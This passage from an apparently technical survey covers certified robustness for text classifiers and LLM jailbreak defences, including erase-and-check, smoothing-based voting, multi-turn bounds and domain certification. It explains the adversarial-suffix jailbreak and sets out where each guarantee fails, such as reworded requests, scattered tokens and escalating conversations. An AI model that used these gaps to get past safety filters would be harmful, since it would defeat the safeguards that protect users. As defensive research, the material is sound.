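Later work improved the proofs for word substitution. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews. It found interval bounds too loose to use on BERT, a much deeper language model.

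### One inserted word

Suppose a sentence has 20 replaceable words with eight alternatives each. Every position then has nine options, so the set contains 9²⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, sentences. Checking a million of them per second would take about 385,000 years, while interval bounds cover them all in one calculation. (The median IMDB review had 10³¹ variants.)

The certificate still doesn't cover the original sentence with "honestly" added at the start. The extra word moves every other word along one place, so most positions now hold a word that isn't on that position's list of allowed words. Shifting an image by one pixel takes it out of a max-norm ball in much the same way. Jia and colleagues left insertions and deletions to future work.

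Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another, so it covers both word substitutions and added tokens. *RS-Del* (2023) certifies a ball in this distance with a form of randomised smoothing that deletes parts of the input instead of adding noise.

Suppose the method deletes each element of a text independently with probability p, and the classifier then gives class y with probability μ. If an attacker replaces r elements, there is a probability pʳ that the random step deletes all of them. What remains is then the same as if the attacker had done nothing. The altered text therefore gets class y with a probability of at least

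μ − 1 + pʳ.

With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.98, this is 0.51 for six replacements and 0.46 for seven, so the majority vote is safe for up to six. *CERT-ED* (2024), which gives an edit-distance certificate for text classifiers, shows that replacements are the worst case, so the same radius also covers insertions and deletions. Both certificates rely on sampling, as smoothing certificates for images do.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, certify texts without sampling. They limit how far one character edit can move the class scores, much as GloRo Nets do for pixel changes. On AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, they certified 38.80% of texts against one edit and 13.93% against two. Adding the word "now" and a space takes four edits, more than either certificate covers.

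### Erasing tokens and checking what remains

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but adding a string of apparently meaningless tokens (the word fragments a model reads) can make a model comply. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes a defence called erase-and-check, which uses a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. In the simplest version, the defence erases the last token, then the last two, and so on up to d tokens. It runs the filter on the full prompt and every shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of them harmful.

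For the proof, suppose the filter flags a request P and an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end. One of the shortened versions is then P, so the filter flags it and the defence rejects the prompt.

It makes no difference which tokens the attacker chose or how. The main experiments use d = 20. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this gives about 10⁹⁰ possible endings, but the defence calls the filter at most 21 times.

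Certification takes much more computation if the added tokens can be elsewhere. The harmful requests in the tests averaged about 16 tokens, so the table uses a request of that length with 20 tokens added.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 531 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 55 billion |

For scattered tokens, Kumar and colleagues went no further than six, which took 28 seconds per prompt with their faster filter.

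They tested two filters. Llama 2, a general language model instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful", flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests. DistilBERT, a small classifier they trained for the task, flagged all 120 of its test requests. These rates were measured without an attack, but they are also the certified detection rates, because the proof guarantees that the erasing step keeps a flagged request flagged after any permitted addition. Without the erasing step, an attack that added 12 tokens reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

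The certified detection rate doesn't fall as the permitted change grows, unlike the certified accuracy of an image classifier. But the risk of false alarms rises, because every extra version is another chance to flag a harmless prompt. A filter that flagged everything would have a certified detection rate of 100%. With endings of up to 20 tokens, the defence correctly passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Those prompts covered topics such as solar energy and Marie Curie, which made them easy to tell from harmful ones. Questions about drug doses or computer security might cause more false alarms.

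### Missed and reworded requests

The guarantee covers a request only if the filter flags it before any tokens are added. Llama 2 missed 8% of the requests, or about 42 of 520, so erase-and-check guarantees nothing for those. DistilBERT flagged all 120 of its test requests, but a filter that misses 2% of such requests would still have a 9% chance of doing so. Its training and test requests also came from the same collection, so it may do worse on requests from elsewhere.

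The guarantee doesn't cover a reworded request, even if the filter flags the original. Erasing tokens recovers the original only if all of it is still there, so no shortened version of a reworded request matches it. The filter has to detect the new wording by itself. Kumar and colleagues name changes to the request itself as a subject for future work.

Certifying the filter on every rewording would require a way to decide which texts make the same request, which is close to the problem the filter was meant to solve. Tramèr and colleagues describe a similar circularity for images in their result about perfect distances. A prompt that passes erase-and-check may still be harmful, because passing shows only that the filter flagged none of the versions checked.

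### Votes over altered prompts

Other defences adapt randomised smoothing to language models. SmoothLLM (2023) makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the model should answer or refuse. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because attack success falls gradually as more characters change. It replaces the assumption with a probability estimated from two known kinds of attack, so the new guarantee is more realistic but depends on future attacks being similarly fragile.

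Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, repair each altered copy, for instance by correcting its spelling or paraphrasing it, before the model reads it. Their theorem states that a vote over N copies leads to a refusal with a probability of at least 1 − ε if the model refuses a single copy with a probability of at least

1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N)).

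For N = 100 and ε = 0.05, this is about 0.62. The vote turns a moderately reliable refusal into a very reliable one, but the theorem can't show that the model will still refuse 62% of single copies under a new attack. Lin and colleagues argue that it will with enough disruption, assuming that refusals increase at least in proportion to the disruption.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) certifies an ℓ0 radius, which limits how many tokens the attacker may change. The method makes several copies of the prompt, removes random tokens from the part of each that an attacker can influence, and combines the model's answers. If each copy keeps 10 of 100 tokens and the attacker has changed five, a copy contains none of the changed tokens 58% of the time. In experiments on the language model Llama 3, the defence reduced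 the success rate of one family of attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. The proof covers only a limited number of changed tokens, whereas a full rewording can change nearly all of them.

Conversations give an attacker several attempts. If a model stays safe with probability at least 0.95 at each turn, the guarantee for ten turns is only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) gets better bounds by grouping similar conversation states and treating moves between groups separately. For GPT-4o, released in 2024, it reports that a conversation stays safe with probability at least 0.55 over five turns and 0.32 over ten. For the older LLaMA-2, the bound falls to 0.02 over 20 turns.

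In these experiments, each of the attacker's messages may differ from a reference message by at most five characters. Liu and colleagues also tested conversations that gradually escalate towards a harmful request. GPT-4o stayed safe over five turns in 78% of them, which is above the bound of 55%, but they state that the proof doesn't cover such conversations. Even for small edits, the theorem needs parameters that hold in the worst case over all safe states of a conversation, while the experiments estimate them from samples.

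### Bounds on average risk

Several recent certificates estimate how often a system fails instead of verifying a neighbourhood. In *Lumos* (2025), the user writes a program that generates random prompts, and the method uses a sample of them to bound the probability of a bad answer. *C-SafeGen* (2026) gives a similar high-probability bound on the risk of unsafe output.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies the idea to the instructions for a language model that screens requests. If such a guardrail misses none of 300 randomly chosen attacks, its true miss rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. A developer who tries 20 sets of instructions on the same attacks may find one that does well by luck. The method corrects for this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error by 20, which raises the limit on the miss rate to about 2%.

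Such a bound can cover reworded requests if the sample includes them. But like certified accuracy, it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses prompts from elsewhere. *BEAVER* (2025) also samples prompts, but the bounds it calculates for each sampled prompt hold with certainty. It found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in a privacy test were risky for each of five models. This helps in comparing or rejecting models, but it doesn't identify which unsampled prompts are safe.

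### A bound for every prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, prove something about all possible prompts, including reworded ones, by limiting the answers instead. They want a specialised chatbot, such as one for medical questions, to stay on topic. A general language model L proposes an answer y to a prompt x. A small guide model G, trained only on the permitted topic, then calculates how likely y is without seeing x. If y has N tokens, the system returns it only if

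L(y given x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y),

where the defender chooses k. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times in total, and then abstains. The probability of returning y is therefore at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y), and no prompt can raise this limit because x doesn't appear in it. For example, if the guide gives each token of a ten-token answer a probability of 1/128, then with k = 2 and one attempt, the limit is 2²⁰ × 2⁻⁷⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵.

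Stricter limits also reject more good answers. On a medical benchmark, the score fell from 73.4% to 66.7% when the system had to keep the probability of every off-topic answer in a test set below 10⁻⁵, and to 47.7% when the limit was 10⁻¹⁰.

The guide is better at identifying a text's topic than at detecting whether the text is true or harmful. Emde and colleagues write that it often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. It also doesn't take the question into account, so a tax chatbot that correctly answers "Once a year" when asked how often to file returns might give the same answer to someone who asks how often to shower.

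The limit also applies to each exact answer separately. Emde and colleagues don't bound the total probability of all unwanted answers, because there are too many to add up. If each word in a 20-word answer can be kept or replaced with one of eight alternatives, the answer has 1.2 × 10¹⁹ versions. Limits of 10⁻¹⁰ on each version add up to more than a billion. Since a probability can't exceed 1, these limits don't rule out that the chatbot will give one of the versions.
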